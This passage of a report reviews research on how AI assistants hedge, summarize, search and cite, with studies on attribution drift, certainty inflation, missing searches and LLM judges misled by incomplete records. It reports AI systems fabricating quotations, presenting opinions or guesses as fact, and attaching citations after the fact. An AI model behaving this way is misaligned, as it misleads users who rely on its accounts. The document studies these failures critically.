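In English, the average range was 23 percentage points wide. Someone with that range who took "likely" to mean about 70 per cent would accept anything from roughly 59 to 81. Averages for the other languages ran from 22 points in Italian to 29 in Hindi. Readers also disagreed with one another, and for some phrases their ranges did not overlap. These figures probably understate the disagreement a little, because the researchers excluded people who read strongly worded answers as doubtful, or very doubtful answers as confident.

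Tao and colleagues found similar disagreement on a larger scale. They collected five ratings for each of 10,000 hedged answers and kept only ratings close to the average that reliable workers had given for that level of confidence. About a quarter of the ratings remained, and only 1,622 answers had three or more left. Some of the discarded ratings reflected careless work rather than honest disagreement.

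Ratings also varied by language. Japanese speakers gave the most confident answers lower values than speakers of any other language, and Italian and Hindi speakers gave the least confident answers higher values than the rest. An assistant that sounded suitably doubtful in German might therefore sound too confident in Italian. Some of this variation could be due to GPT-5 mini, which may have written stronger hedges in some languages than others. The researchers did not have native speakers check the phrases in all seven languages before the ratings began.

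Terranova and colleagues also tested 23 versions of open models, with up to 32 billion parameters, on multiple-choice questions. They compared internal probabilities, agreement among repeated answers, hedges, and stated percentages. Internal probabilities were the best calibrated. Stated percentages were the worst, and they clustered heavily at multiples of five. This is compatible with Tao and colleagues' table, where percentages did better, because that table measured discrimination rather than calibration. When the questions had no options to choose from, hedges were better calibrated than internal probabilities, but both were poor, with calibration errors of 0.49 for hedges and 0.54 for internal probabilities. The models' own confidence did not match the ranges that people read into their hedges in either format.

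*Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (Yeh, Dong and colleagues, 2026) represents each hedge as a spread of probabilities. Two phrases might both average 70 per cent, but readers could agree closely on one and differ widely on the other. The method estimates how confident an answer sounds, corrects this estimate using questions with known answers, and looks up phrases whose average and spread are similar to the corrected estimate. A language model then rewrites the answer with those phrases. This improved calibration by up to 58 per cent. However, language models, not people, supplied the readings for the dictionary of phrases, so any difference between how models and people understand "likely" would carry over into the rewritten answers. Official probability scales address differences in interpretation by giving each word an agreed range.

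### Whether hedging makes answers useless

Users may prefer decisive answers and take constant hedging for incompetence, an objection Yona and colleagues discuss. A baker who asks when the allergen rule took effect wants a date. If every sentence in the reply contains "may" or "possibly", the baker might reasonably decide the assistant is no help and look elsewhere.

Yona and colleagues reply that an assistant can limit its hedges to particular details, such as a single date in a long answer. They add that leaving out every uncertain claim would remove many correct ones, while stating them all plainly would leave the errors unmarked. Hedging keeps the correct claims in the answer and gives the reader a reason to check any uncertain claim before relying on it.

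The objection is therefore sound against uniform hedging but much weaker against selective hedging. How well selective hedging works depends on where models put their hedges, and the evidence on that is discouraging. Still, an assistant has good reason to leave well-supported claims plain, because the difference between a hedged and an unhedged sentence seems more dependable than the difference between two hedges. "The agency published its final rule in March. It probably took effect in July" gives the baker a firm date and an uncertain one. Adding "probably" to the first sentence would make the answer more cautious but less informative.

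## How summaries lose track of who said what

An assistant can hedge to show its own doubt, but the documents it summarizes also contain other people's doubts and opinions. The assistant has to make clear whose they are. *Attribution drift* occurs when a view that a source attributes to someone becomes a plain statement of fact in the summary.

The table follows an invented remark by a senator through two rounds of shortening.

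| Version | Wording | What a reader can no longer tell |
|---|---|---|
| News report | A senator told the hearing that she feared the app let a foreign government read users' messages. | Her exact words |
| Summary | The app is seen as letting a foreign government read users' messages. | Who sees it that way |
| Shorter summary | The app lets a foreign government read users' messages. | That this was someone's opinion |

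The first eight words of the news report, which give the speaker, the occasion and the doubt, are the easiest part to drop. Cutting them nearly halves the sentence and still leaves a grammatical statement about the app. Cutting the other nine would remove what the senator feared.

### The TikTok documents

In *Not Wrong, But Untrue*, Hagar, Agustianto and Diakopoulos (2025) tested three AI tools on a reporting task and found that attribution drift was one of two common errors. They collected 300 documents on the legal fight over banning TikTok in the United States: 150 news articles, 145 legal documents and five academic papers. In July and August 2025, they gave 10, 100 or all 300 of these to ChatGPT, Gemini 2.5 Pro and NotebookLM, a Google tool that answers from uploaded documents and cites them. They asked five questions, ranging from the main arguments for a ban to a point-by-point account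 of one Supreme Court case, with page numbers.

One of the researchers checked the 40 responses sentence by sentence. Twelve responses, or 30 per cent, contained at least one statement that the documents did not support. The rate was 13 per cent for NotebookLM and 40 per cent for each of the other two tools.

The tools added interpretation more often than they invented names or numbers, which made up few of the errors. One article, for example, was described as "written for a general audience" without any support in the text. The tools also dropped attributions, presenting a senator's opinion from a hearing as an undisputed statement about TikTok's dangers and concerns quoted in a news article as their own assertions. More seriously, several responses contained fabricated quotations, and ChatGPT presented the ban as retaliation for Chinese policy, which the document it cited did not mention.

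The paper doesn't count attribution drift separately, and its counts of responses are inconsistent. According to the description of the method, ChatGPT gave 10 responses, because it accepted at most 100 documents, and Gemini gave 15. But the results list six faulty responses out of 15 for ChatGPT and four out of 10 for Gemini, so the two tools' counts were probably swapped. If the counts are switched back, multiplying them by the average number of errors per faulty response gives 36 errors, which fits the paper's statement that five errors made up 14 per cent of the total. The printed counts give 31, which doesn't fit. Either way, 40 per cent of each tool's responses were faulty.

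NotebookLM's advantage is less certain than it looks from the percentages. If all three tools were equally prone to error, a gap at least this large between NotebookLM and the other two would still appear by chance about 15 per cent of the time. Hagar and colleagues describe their findings as directional. Their study covered one topic and used one annotator, and the tools have changed since. NotebookLM's citations may have helped, although a citation doesn't guarantee that the cited page supports the claim.

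### Summaries that claim more than the source

A summary can also name the right source but make its claim too broad. Suppose a court rules that an agency could not fine one company without a hearing, and an assistant writes that the court ruled that agencies cannot fine companies without a hearing. The ruling may have depended on a statute that governs only that agency.

Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, checked whether 4,900 summaries by ten models drew broader conclusions than the original texts. They counted a conclusion as broad if it dropped a limit on whom it covered, moved a result from the past tense to the present, or turned a finding into a recommendation. One original text reported that two stated doses of a diabetes drug had worked better than a placebo over 26 weeks in certain young patients. Llama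 3.3 70B called the drug "an effective and safe treatment option" for young people with the disease.

Of the 100 medical abstracts in the study, 20 contained a broad conclusion. The table shows how many of the summaries did.

| Model | Simple request for a summary | Told to avoid inaccuracies |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 89 | 93 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65 | 80 |
| DeepSeek | 46 | 87 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31 | 24 |

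For the first three models, the increase over the original abstracts was 26 to 73 percentage points. The Claude models' summaries did not differ significantly from the originals. Asking for accuracy made most models worse, for unknown reasons. On full-length articles, the odds of a broad conclusion were nearly five times as high in the models' summaries as in summaries by medical experts, though that comparison included no Claude models.

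The criteria are grammatical, so changing "was" to "is" counts even if the broader claim is well supported, which Peters and Chin-Yee did not assess. In a policy summary, though, a change of tense can matter a great deal, because changing "the agency required" to "the agency requires" implies that the rule still applies.

All of these models are now old. The closest test of newer models measured how certain a text sounds rather than how much it covers. In *From 'May' to 'Is'*, Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave five models single sentences from scientific papers and radiology reports, and asked for a paraphrase, a version in the style of *The New York Times*, or a version for patients. Another model then compared each result with the original and judged which sounded more certain.

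Even plain paraphrases of scientific findings changed the level of certainty in 38 to 64 per cent of cases, depending on the model. Rewriting in a news style caused more changes. Claude Haiku 4.5's rate rose from 48 to 75 per cent, partly because it adopted phrases such as "Scientists have discovered". Most models raised certainty 1.5 to 2 times as often as they lowered it. Repeated paraphrasing made this worse for the medical sentences. Claude Haiku 4.5 had raised the certainty of 20 per cent of them after one paraphrase and 40 per cent after five. Telling the models to preserve certainty helped but did not solve the problem.

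These figures include slight changes, and human raters often disagreed about which of two sentences sounded more certain. Journalists also inflate claims, and Belem and colleagues cite earlier estimates that media coverage does so for about 30 per cent of scientific findings.

A single word in a clinical note can change a patient's care, since "possible pneumonia" may call for another scan and "pneumonia" for immediate treatment. Du, Lu and Qu (2026), in *Possible or Definite?*, had three models summarize 1,200 clinical documents for other clinicians or rewrite them for patients. When not told to preserve doubt, the models kept the original level of certainty less than half the time and turned about two in five findings marked as uncertain into definite statements.

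### Why checking the facts is not enough

A summary can misstate what has been established even when every fact in it is true. If the senator was right about the app, the shortest version of her remark is true, and a fact-checker would pass it. But the hearing established only that she feared something, and a reader of the summary would think someone had shown it to be true.

*FACTWASH* (Kwon, 2026) studied this problem in the notes that AI systems store for later use. In one example, a user tells an assistant that "someone said Alice was promoted this morning". The assistant stores a note that Alice became an administrator on a particular date, and a later step uses the note to give her access she should not have.

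Kwon tested whether a language model could catch such notes by comparing them with their sources. Of 20 real notes that Kwon had judged misleading, Claude Haiku 4.5 caught six and the newer Claude Sonnet 5 caught ten. One explanation they gave for passing a misleading note was that it captured the "core fact". Kwon had asked them whether the note would mislead a reader, but in effect they checked whether the claim was still there. A simple program that looked for missing hedges and attributions caught 19 of the 20, though about one in four of its warnings was a false alarm. The program did much worse than Haiku on deliberately unusual wording, because no list can cover all the ways people express doubt.

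The problem is more common with some kinds of material than others. Of 20 faulty notes based on hearsay, 11 had lost a hedge, an attribution or a similar qualification. Of 29 faulty notes based on business emails, two had, and the rest contained wrong or invented claims. Kwon wrote the hearsay examples to provoke the error and was the only person to label the notes, so the hearsay share of 55 per cent is an upper bound for that setting.

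An assistant doesn't need to keep every attribution. Kwon points out that leaving out "according to the AP" is part of summarizing news. If the Associated Press reports that the Senate passed a bill on Tuesday, nobody is likely to dispute it, and the reader loses little more than a source to check. The senator's fear about the app needs attribution because it is an opinion on a contested question.

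### Which doubts survive when an assistant shortens its notes

An assistant working on a long task may shorten its notes several times before it writes a summary, and it can lose an attribution each time. In an August 2026 experiment, Kwon's *Explicit, Not Longer* (2026) tested whether the form of a note affects what survives shortening.

Kwon wrote each of 60 claims in two forms with the same information. The first form put the source and the doubt in brackets. For the allergen rule, this might be "The rule took effect in July (per a trade newsletter; unconfirmed)". The second form put them on separate lines labelled SOURCE and CERTAINTY. A model then had to compress eight notes, including the one being tested, into 25 or 12 words. A model that saw only the compressed text judged whether it presented the claim as fact, presented it with some doubt, or left it out. These are the results for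 Claude Haiku 4.5 with 25 words.

| What happened to the claim | Doubt in brackets | Doubt in labelled lines |
|---|---|---|
| Kept, with its doubt | 21% | 44% |
| Kept as plain fact | 28% | 11% |
| Left out | 52% | 45% |

The doubt remained in 30 per cent of the labelled notes and 14 per cent of the bracketed ones across both lengths. The figures for Claude Sonnet 4.5 were 56 and 41 per cent. Kwon then wrote 60 new claims and published a prediction before running the test again on Haiku. The difference was almost the same, at 15.6 percentage points.

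Kwon tried four more forms to find out what kept the doubt in the summaries. Labels helped both models, by about 10 points for Haiku and 13 for Sonnet. Adding an irrelevant sentence to the bracketed note helped neither. Stating the doubt in full sentences, as in "This came from a trade newsletter. It is unconfirmed", made a large difference for Haiku and almost none for Sonnet. Kwon therefore recommends stating the doubt explicitly but doesn't claim to know why it works.

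The labelled form did worst on claims whose sources disagreed, because it had only one line for the source. Policy summaries will also have to deal with conflicting sources. For example, official sources give different dates for the adoption of the EU's AI Act amendment, and a note with room for only one source would have to cram in both or omit one.

The experiment used extreme compression, and the effect was small when the models could write longer summaries. Both models come from Anthropic, and Kwon wrote all the claims. An earlier run with only ten claims found no reliable difference.

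Summaries may be especially likely to drop doubt that was expressed in speech. *Effects of Transcript Compression on LLM-based Medical Misinformation Detection* (2026) found that summarizing transcripts of Japanese medical videos reduced the rate of conversational hedges and raised the rate of formal hedges by a smaller amount. Hearings and press conferences are also spoken, so summaries of them could lose a speaker's hesitation in the same way, although nobody seems to have tested this.

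### How models treat hearsay

Even when an attribution survives, it helps only if the next reader, which may be another model, takes it into account. In *Hearsay or Fact?*, Jhang (October 2026) compared how hearsay and stated facts affect models' estimates. Each model read a short description of a scene and estimated how likely a statement about it was to be true. In separate requests, it made the estimate again with one more sentence, introduced by either "Here is something else you learned" or "Someone said that".

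Jhang tested 15 set-ups, including current models such as Claude Sonnet 5.5. Sentences presented as fact moved the estimates by an average of 16 to 29 percentage points in the expected direction. Hearsay moved them 2.0 to 8.9 points less in 13 of the set-ups, and the other two showed no clear difference. GPT-6.1 Sol's estimates moved by an average of about 25 points for a fact and 20 for the same sentence as hearsay, so an anonymous report had most of the effect of a fact.

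Hearsay sometimes pushed an estimate the wrong way. In an item about college football players, the extra sentence was that the players were all ten years old. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite's estimate fell from 95 per cent to 0 when this was presented as fact, but rose to 99 per cent when "someone said" it, apparently because the model treated the rumor as absurd. Such reversals were more common with hearsay than with stated fact in all seven set-ups where Jhang compared the two.

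It is hard to say whether the models discounted hearsay too little, because nobody asked people the same questions. Jhang also tried only one wording, "Someone said that", which doesn't name a source. Naming a ministry or an unreliable website could have a different effect.

A related experiment suggests that naming the source may not be enough. In *Manufactured Confidence* (2026), also by Kwon, AI agents used stored notes to decide whether to grant access. They acted on how confidently a note was worded, whether or not it named a source. An assistant that writes "According to a trade newsletter, the rule took effect in July" keeps the attribution, but another model could still treat the date as settled. The assistant could include the doubt by writing "A trade newsletter reported a July start, which the agency has not confirmed."

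## Web search and citations

An assistant can report that a trade newsletter gave a July start date only if it has found the newsletter. Suppose the baker asks an assistant with web search when the allergen rule took effect. The language model first decides whether to search. If it does, it writes one or more short queries, and a search engine returns a list of pages. The model reads some of these pages, or excerpts from them, then writes an answer and attaches links to some of its sentences. A mistake at any step can leave a guess in the answer, and the model may attach a link to that guess.

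### Deciding whether to search

On 3 January 2026, the United States attacked Caracas and captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Hours later, the magazine *Wired* asked several AI services about it, and ChatGPT replied, "That didn't happen." *Wired* called such answers "expected behavior", because the model's knowledge cutoff was September 2024.

CJR's *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don't They?* (2026), an article from Columbia University's Tow Center for Digital Journalism, argues that the training cutoff doesn't explain ChatGPT's wrong answer. When the Tow Center asked the same question two days later, on 5 January, ChatGPT searched the web and answered correctly. OpenAI is unlikely to have retrained the model in that time, so the cutoff can't explain why the answers differed. The Tow Center concludes that ChatGPT was inconsistent about when to search, and calls the failure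 a product defect.

This is the most likely explanation, though two answers aren't enough to prove it. By 5 January there was far more coverage to find, and OpenAI may have changed how ChatGPT handled the question after the first reports. AI companies don't disclose how their services choose which questions to search for. Perplexity, an AI search service that gave a similar denial, told *Wired* that it had flagged the question as "likely fraud" and so used less computing power on it.

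ChatGPT's denial was a guess, but its wording didn't show that. Training data that ends in September 2024 contains no evidence about January 2026, so it could support at most "I have no record of this, and my information ends in September 2024." Saying "That didn't happen" also requires the assumption that nothing relevant has changed since. Presidents are seldom captured, so that assumption would usually be right, but no source stated it. The error is worse than a wrong date in one respect, because it could persuade readers that accurate news reports they have seen are false. Perplexity's answer included the limit "as of late 2025" but also suggested that any reports of a capture came from misinformation.

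Models differ widely in how often they search when they need to. In *Confident Fools or Careful Searchers?*, Pathirage and Srijomkwan (2026) gave five commercial models 200 multiple-choice questions on general knowledge and 200 about news from 17 and 18 November 2025, which they believed came after the models' training. GPT-5 mini and Grok 4 Fast searched for at least 90 per cent of the news questions and for 1 per cent of the general-knowledge questions. Mistral Small searched for only 39 of 191 news questions and got 38 of those right. For 90 of the remaining 152, it replied that it had too little information, even though it had a search tool.

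The wording of a question also made a difference. Over half of the news questions contained a time cue (a year or a word such as "recent"), while only one of the general questions did. Pathirage and Srijomkwan scored each model by taking the share of news questions it searched for and answered correctly, then subtracting roughly the share it didn't search for. GPT-5 mini and Grok 4 Fast scored about 0.84 on questions with a time cue and 0.57 to 0.58 on those without. Some of that drop may reflect searches that found nothing useful, which also lower the score. Still, many policy questions, like the tenant's about objecting by email, have no time cue.

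More searching does not always produce better answers. In *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents*, Amani, Lee and colleagues (2026) sent the same 1,000 prompts from real conversations to four models. A language model scored the answers for factual accuracy on a scale up to 5. When a prompt had led a model to search, the researchers also scored that model's answer with search turned off.

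| Model | Prompts that led to a search | Accuracy with search | Accuracy on the same prompts without search |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3 | 140 | 3.50 | 2.81 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 584 | 3.13 | 2.50 |
| Grok 4.3 | 766 | 3.81 | 3.30 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 825 | 3.29 | 3.41 |

The scores don't support a ranking of the models, because each model searched on a different set of prompts. Within each row, three of the models scored higher with search, and Claude scored slightly lower. GPT-5.3 searched least, but its answers averaged 3.97 on the prompts where it didn't search, so many of those prompts probably didn't need a search.

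Developers' instructions explain part of the difference in how often models search the web. When Amani and colleagues gave OpenAI's older o4-mini the search instructions written for GPT-5.3, it searched on 478 prompts instead of 634. When they gave GPT-5.3 the instructions for o4-mini, it searched on 169 prompts instead of 140. The choice of model therefore mattered more than the instructions.

Both studies of search decisions tested the models through APIs, and the apps can behave quite differently. *Sources of Truth* (2026), an audit of answers about mental health, found that GPT-5.4 mini cited only 31 different websites through the API, while the ChatGPT app cited 641 in English alone.

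### Finding the right page

Once a model searches, its answer depends heavily on which pages it finds. In *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026) tested six chatbots on fresh news over 14 days in February 2026. All six had web search and instructions to cite their sources. Each day the researchers took new articles from six regional services of BBC News, in English, French, Arabic, Hindi, Russian and Turkish, and had a language model write 150 multiple-choice questions, for a total of 2,100. Each question was about a specific detail such as a figure, a name or a place.

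| Chatbot | Correct answers | Answers with at least one link | Correct when the question had a false premise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 95.6% | 98.3% | Not tested |
| Grok 4 | 95.0% | 88.1% | 70% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 93.7% | 84.7% | 55% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 90.4% | 96.2% | 46% |
| GPT-5 | 85.0% | 97.8% | 19% |
| GPT-4o mini | 69.0% | 86.2% | Not tested |

Four of the six models were right more than 90 per cent of the time about events that the BBC had reported within the previous day or so. Links were a poor guide to accuracy. GPT-5 included them in nearly every answer but ranked fifth in accuracy, while Gemini 3 Pro included them least often and ranked third.

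Suzgun and colleagues also turned off web search for the questions from the US and Canada service. Accuracy fell from 89–97 per cent to 51–61 per cent. Random guessing among five options would score 20 per cent, so the chatbots correctly answered many questions about events they could not have known about. New events often involve familiar people and long-running disputes, which makes some details easy to guess.

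On one day in April, the researchers asked the questions both with and without answer options. Accuracy was 86.9 per cent with options and about 71 per cent without them, and the lower figure is the better guide to ordinary use.

Three language models sorted the 1,497 errors by cause and attributed 71.5 per cent to retrieval failures. In 38.8 per cent of the errors, the chatbot had failed to find a relevant page. In another 32.7 per cent, it had found a page on the right subject with different details. For example, a BBC Hindi article reported that Indians make up 7 per cent of the world's merchant sailors, but chatbots found English pages that gave 10 to 12 per cent. Chatbots misread the correct page in only 3.3 per cent of the errors, and overrode what they had found with their own reasoning or prior beliefs in 8.2 per cent.

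These percentages describe weaker systems more than strong ones. GPT-4o mini alone made 651 of the 1,497 errors, calculated from the accuracy figures. The three models that classified the errors all agreed on only 54.5 per cent of them. Retrieval failures can come from the chatbot as well as the search engine, because the chatbot writes the queries and picks the pages. The study also provides little evidence about attribution drift. Lost qualifiers, such as the difference between "proposed" and "enacted", caused 1.5 per cent of the errors, but questions about names and figures seldom test for them.

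BBC News is well indexed, and Suzgun and colleagues expect chatbots to do worse with less prominent sources. Consistent with that, accuracy was 79 per cent for Hindi and 89 to 91 per cent for the other five services. When answering Hindi questions, chatbots cited English Wikipedia more than any Hindi news outlet. The researchers sent every question from servers in the United States, which may have favored English pages. A notice from a small agency could be at least as hard to find as a local Hindi news story, though the study didn't test official documents.

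Publishing correct information doesn't ensure that an assistant will use it. The British fact-checking charity Full Fact (2026) found that several models repeated false claims both before and after its fact checks appeared. For a separate report, *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, Full Fact staff asked leading chatbots the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks. Many answers were reliable, but some presented an outdated policy as current or applied one UK nation's rules to the whole country. In a few cases, a chatbot's answer to the same question changed substantially from one day to the next, as ChatGPT's did about Maduro.

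### When the question is wrong

People often misremember a detail when they ask about the news. To test how chatbots handle this, Suzgun and colleagues altered one fact in each of 100 questions and gave them to four chatbots, with "insufficient information" as a sixth option. The last column of the table shows the results. GPT-5 scored 19 per cent, barely above the 17 per cent expected from guessing. The same four chatbots had scored between 88 and 96 per cent on ordinary questions from the same service.

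One question was what percentage of a policy programme the White House had begun or completed "according to the Heritage Foundation". The article gave a figure of 53 per cent but attributed it to the Center for Progressive Reform. A chatbot that chose 53 per cent because the number matched would have credited it to the wrong source, and a reader would have had no reason to suspect the error.

Noticing the false detail and choosing the right answer were partly separate skills. Claude flagged 78 per cent of the false premises but answered correctly only 46 per cent of the time, while Grok flagged 59 per cent and answered correctly 70 per cent of the time. GPT-5 accepted the false premise in 64 per cent of cases. A flag is useful even when the final answer is wrong, because it warns the reader to check the question.

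The test used subtle changes designed to mislead, on four days of English-language news, so the scores probably overstate how often ordinary slips cause errors. Telling an assistant to be more suspicious of its users would be a poor remedy, because assistants can also reject true premises, as Perplexity did in the Maduro case. To avoid both accepting false premises and rejecting true ones, an assistant has to check the premise against current reports before it answers.

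### Checking whether citations support the claims

After an assistant has written its answer, the reader still needs to know which page supports which claim. Two common measures of this, which Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) describe in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, are citation precision and citation recall. *Citation precision* is the share of citations that support the claim they accompany. *Citation recall* is the share of claims that have a supporting citation:

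$$\text{precision} = \frac{\text{citations that support their claim}}{\text{all citations}}, \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{\text{claims with a supporting citation}}{\text{all claims}}$$

Here is how they apply to an answer with four claims about the invented allergen rule.

| Claim | Pages cited | Support |
|---|---|---|
| The agency published the final rule in March | Gazette notice | Yes |
| The rule adds sesame to the list of allergens | Gazette notice and trade newsletter | Yes, from both |
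| The rule took effect in July | Gazette notice | No, the notice gives no such date |
| Inspectors can fine shops that break the rule | None | No |

Three of the four citations support their claims, so precision is 75 per cent. Two of the four claims have support, so recall is 50 per cent. If the assistant removed the link from the July claim, precision would rise to 100 per cent, but recall would stay at 50 per cent. An audit that reports only precision can therefore make an answer with many uncited claims look well documented.

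*Measuring Google AI Overviews* (Xu and Iqbal, 2026), the largest of several audits from 2026, examined the AI-written answers that appear with Google's search results. The study submitted 55,393 trending queries between 13 March and 21 April and split the answers into 98,020 claims. The cited pages did not support 11 per cent of the claims. The credibility of the cited websites had little to do with whether they supported the claims, so a link to a reputable site is weak evidence that the sentence next to it is accurate.

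*Research agents*, which run many searches and write long reports, also have trouble with citations. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) summarizes two earlier tests. In one, the share of citations that supported the claim ranged from 78 per cent for OpenAI's Deep Research to 94 per cent for Claude with search. In the other, which used 100 tasks based on real requests to Perplexity, the best system scored 65 per cent for citation quality. The two tests scored citations differently, so their results aren't directly comparable.

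A research agent can also lose a citation between reading and writing. Often, one model takes notes on web pages and another writes the report from those notes. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (2026) traces mistakes in finished reports back to the model that made them. Its categories include sentences with no citation even though their supporting notes had a source, and sentences whose citations omit the source they needed. In both cases the claim could have been checked, but the reader doesn't get the link. Amani and colleagues found that ordinary chatbots also made some claims that came from search results without citing them. Claims that matched none of the results had poor factual accuracy.

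For the European Broadcasting Union's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (EBU, 2025), journalists at 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries assessed more than 3,000 complete answers from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. They found at least one significant problem in 45 per cent of the answers, serious sourcing problems in 31 per cent and major accuracy problems in 20 per cent. Gemini did worst, mainly because of its sourcing. According to CGTN (2025), Gemini misreported changes to a law on disposable vapes, while ChatGPT named Francis as the current pope several months after his death.

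These rates are much higher than the error rates in the BBC news study partly because the journalists judged whole answers, including their sourcing, while Suzgun and colleagues scored one detail per question. The assistants may also have improved since. Security Management's *With AI News Summaries, Verify Then Trust* reports that the share of answers with significant problems fell from 51 per cent in an earlier BBC test to 37 per cent in the BBC's part of the study. The EBU was still using its 2025 figures in July 2026, according to Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026), so those figures don't describe current models.

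Readers are unlikely to catch many of these errors by following the links. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026) found that ChatGPT cited an average of 14.7 different sources per answer, while the other three services in the audit cited between 7.3 and 8.4. Reeves (2026) notes in *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms* that only one in four ChatGPT users say they click through to links. *From Fluent to Verifiable* (2026) proposes that research agents link each key claim to the specific evidence for it, which would at least save readers from searching every cited source to check one claim.

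### Citations added after the fact

A page can support a claim without having influenced it. A model might write from its training data that an agency published a rule in March, then cite a gazette notice that happens to agree. Wallat and colleagues call this *post-rationalization*. They call a citation faithful only if the page supports the claim and helped to produce it. Some systems are designed to write the whole answer first and then search for pages to cite.

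Whether the model searches before or after writing a claim makes no difference to a reader checking the March date, because the notice states the date either way. The order matters when the model's memory is wrong or out of date. A model that reads first has a chance to correct itself, but one that looks for support for a finished sentence will tend to pick pages that agree with it, and many web pages still state outdated rules.

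A cited page sometimes shares only a few words with the claim. In an example from Wallat and colleagues, a model generates the claim that Berlin is the capital of Germany and cites a document about Berlin's nightlife. The researchers tested for this kind of word-matching in Command R+, a model that Cohere trained to answer from documents with citations. They collected its cited answers to questions from real users, then pasted short cited phrases, such as "Emperor penguin", each onto the end of a different document and asked the question again. The phrase alone supports nothing, so a model that relied on the documents' content should have ignored it.

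Command R+ cited the altered document in 12 per cent of cases when the document was a random one. The rate was 57 per cent when the document was relevant to the question but the model hadn't cited it before, and 55 per cent when the model had cited it for something else.

Wallat and colleagues conclude that up to 57 per cent of citations lack faithfulness, but their experiment doesn't support so broad a claim. The 57 per cent is the share of altered documents that the model cited. Those documents were already about the right subject, so with the added phrase some may have looked like reasonable support. The experiment shows that matching words can lead a model to cite a document, but it doesn't measure how many ordinary citations arise this way. It also covers only one model, from 2024. Wallat and colleagues also suggest testing citations by changing the relevant fact in the cited page. If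 the answer still gives the old fact and cites the same page, the page was not its source.

### Genuine citations to superseded rules

If an assistant repeated the superseded handwriting rule from the 2023 commentary on section 574b and cited that commentary, it would score 100 per cent for both citation precision and recall, because these metrics measure only whether the cited sources support the claims. Filtering search results by date avoids this error for German statutes only because someone recorded when each version was in force.

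Developers sometimes have a second model, called an *LLM judge*, check an answer before the user sees it. They may also give the judge an amendment record, which lists which documents have replaced which. These records are seldom complete. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (Shah, Kakade and Patel, 2026) tests how judges perform when entries are missing.

One test used 48 pairs of internet technical standards in which the newer had replaced the older. The publisher's index lists every replacement, so the correct answers were known. For each pair, a judge reviewed an answer that cited the older standard as of a date when it was no longer in force. The judge saw the titles, dates and abstracts of both standards, without any sentence that mentioned the replacement. An answer counted as caught only if the judge gave the replacement as the reason.

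With a correct amendment record, every judge caught all 48 outdated citations except Gemma, which caught 47. Shah and colleagues then deleted half the replacements from the record. The table shows how many of the 24 affected citations each judge caught.

| Judge | No record | Record lists the old standard as "in force" | "No replacement recorded" | "In force", marked as an unverified note | "In force", with a warning that the record is incomplete |
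|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 | 1 | 6 | 18 | 22 |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 | 9 | 10 | 24 | 23 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 17 | 9 | 11 | 17 | 17 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 13 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 5 |

Every judge did worse with the incomplete record than with no record, even though it had both documents in front of it. The result was similar when Shah and colleagues deleted a different random half. In most of the missed cases, the judge passed the answer without comment. "No replacement recorded" was true, but the judges caught far fewer outdated citations when they saw it. They seem to have treated a missing entry as evidence that nothing had changed. A model makes the same mistake when it denies Maduro's capture because it has no record of it.

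When the record was presented as unverified, or came with a warning that it was incomplete, every judge except Gemma again caught most of the wrong answers it had stopped catching. False alarms also returned. The test included 48 correct answers that cited an older standard which a newer one had updated but not replaced. GPT-5.5 wrongly flagged eight of these with no record, none with the incomplete record, and eight again when the warning was added. It apparently went back to judging from the texts alone.

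A developer who uses such a record should therefore tell the judge that the record may have gaps, and provide the newer document if one exists. Providing the newer document is harder. The judge always had both documents in the experiment, but an assistant that retrieved only the 2023 commentary would give the judge nothing to compare it with.

Laws are also harder to check than these standards. Shah and colleagues tested only complete replacements, but a law can be amended and stay in force. The EU's Digital Omnibus changed some dates in the AI Act without replacing it, and Section 574b has new wording under the same number. A judge that looked only for replaced documents would accept a citation to the old text of either.

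## Labelling each claim by its source

Some claims in a summary have no current source to cite, so the assistant has to describe their basis another way. Intelligence analysts have a similar task, because their reports combine what an agency has learned with how its analysts interpret it. The US government has written rules for distinguishing the two.

### Rules for analysts and encyclopedia editors

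The Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which oversees the US intelligence agencies, published Intelligence Community Directive 203 (ICD 203), *Analytic Standards*, in 2015. Under the directive, analysts should clearly distinguish underlying information from their own assumptions and judgments. An assumption is something an analyst supposes to frame or support an argument. A judgment is a conclusion based on information, analysis and assumptions.

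The analyst should state any assumption that an argument depends on or that fills an important gap, and explain what follows if it is wrong. Where appropriate, the analyst should also name signs that would change the judgment. The table applies this to the invented allergen rule.

| Part of the report | Allergen rule |
|---|---|
| Information | The agency published the final rule in March |
| Assumption | The rule follows the usual interval of a few months |
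| Judgment | The rule probably took effect in July |
| If the assumption is wrong | The rule may have started earlier or later |
| What would change the judgment | A start date in the text of the rule |

If an assistant wrote only "The rule probably took effect in July," the baker would see its judgment but not the assumption behind it. The assumption is at least as useful, because the baker can use it to work out what to look for in the rule.

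ODNI's directive also gives probability words fixed meanings. Analysts must choose terms from one of two sets, and ODNI strongly encourages them not to mix the sets.

| Probability | First set | Second set |
|---|---|---|
| 1–5% | Almost no chance | Remote |
| 5–20% | Very unlikely | Highly improbable |
| 20–45% | Unlikely | Improbable |
| 45–55% | Roughly even chance | Roughly even odds |
| 55–80% | Likely | Probable |
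| 80–95% | Very likely | Highly probable |
| 95–99% | Almost certain | Nearly certain |

"Likely" still covers 25 percentage points on the scale, about as wide as the average range that English speakers read into a hedged answer in the study by Terranova, Birch and Ross. The scale helps because everyone who knows it places the range between the same two numbers. Most people who use an AI assistant have never seen it, so the assistant would have to show the scale or put percentages beside the words.

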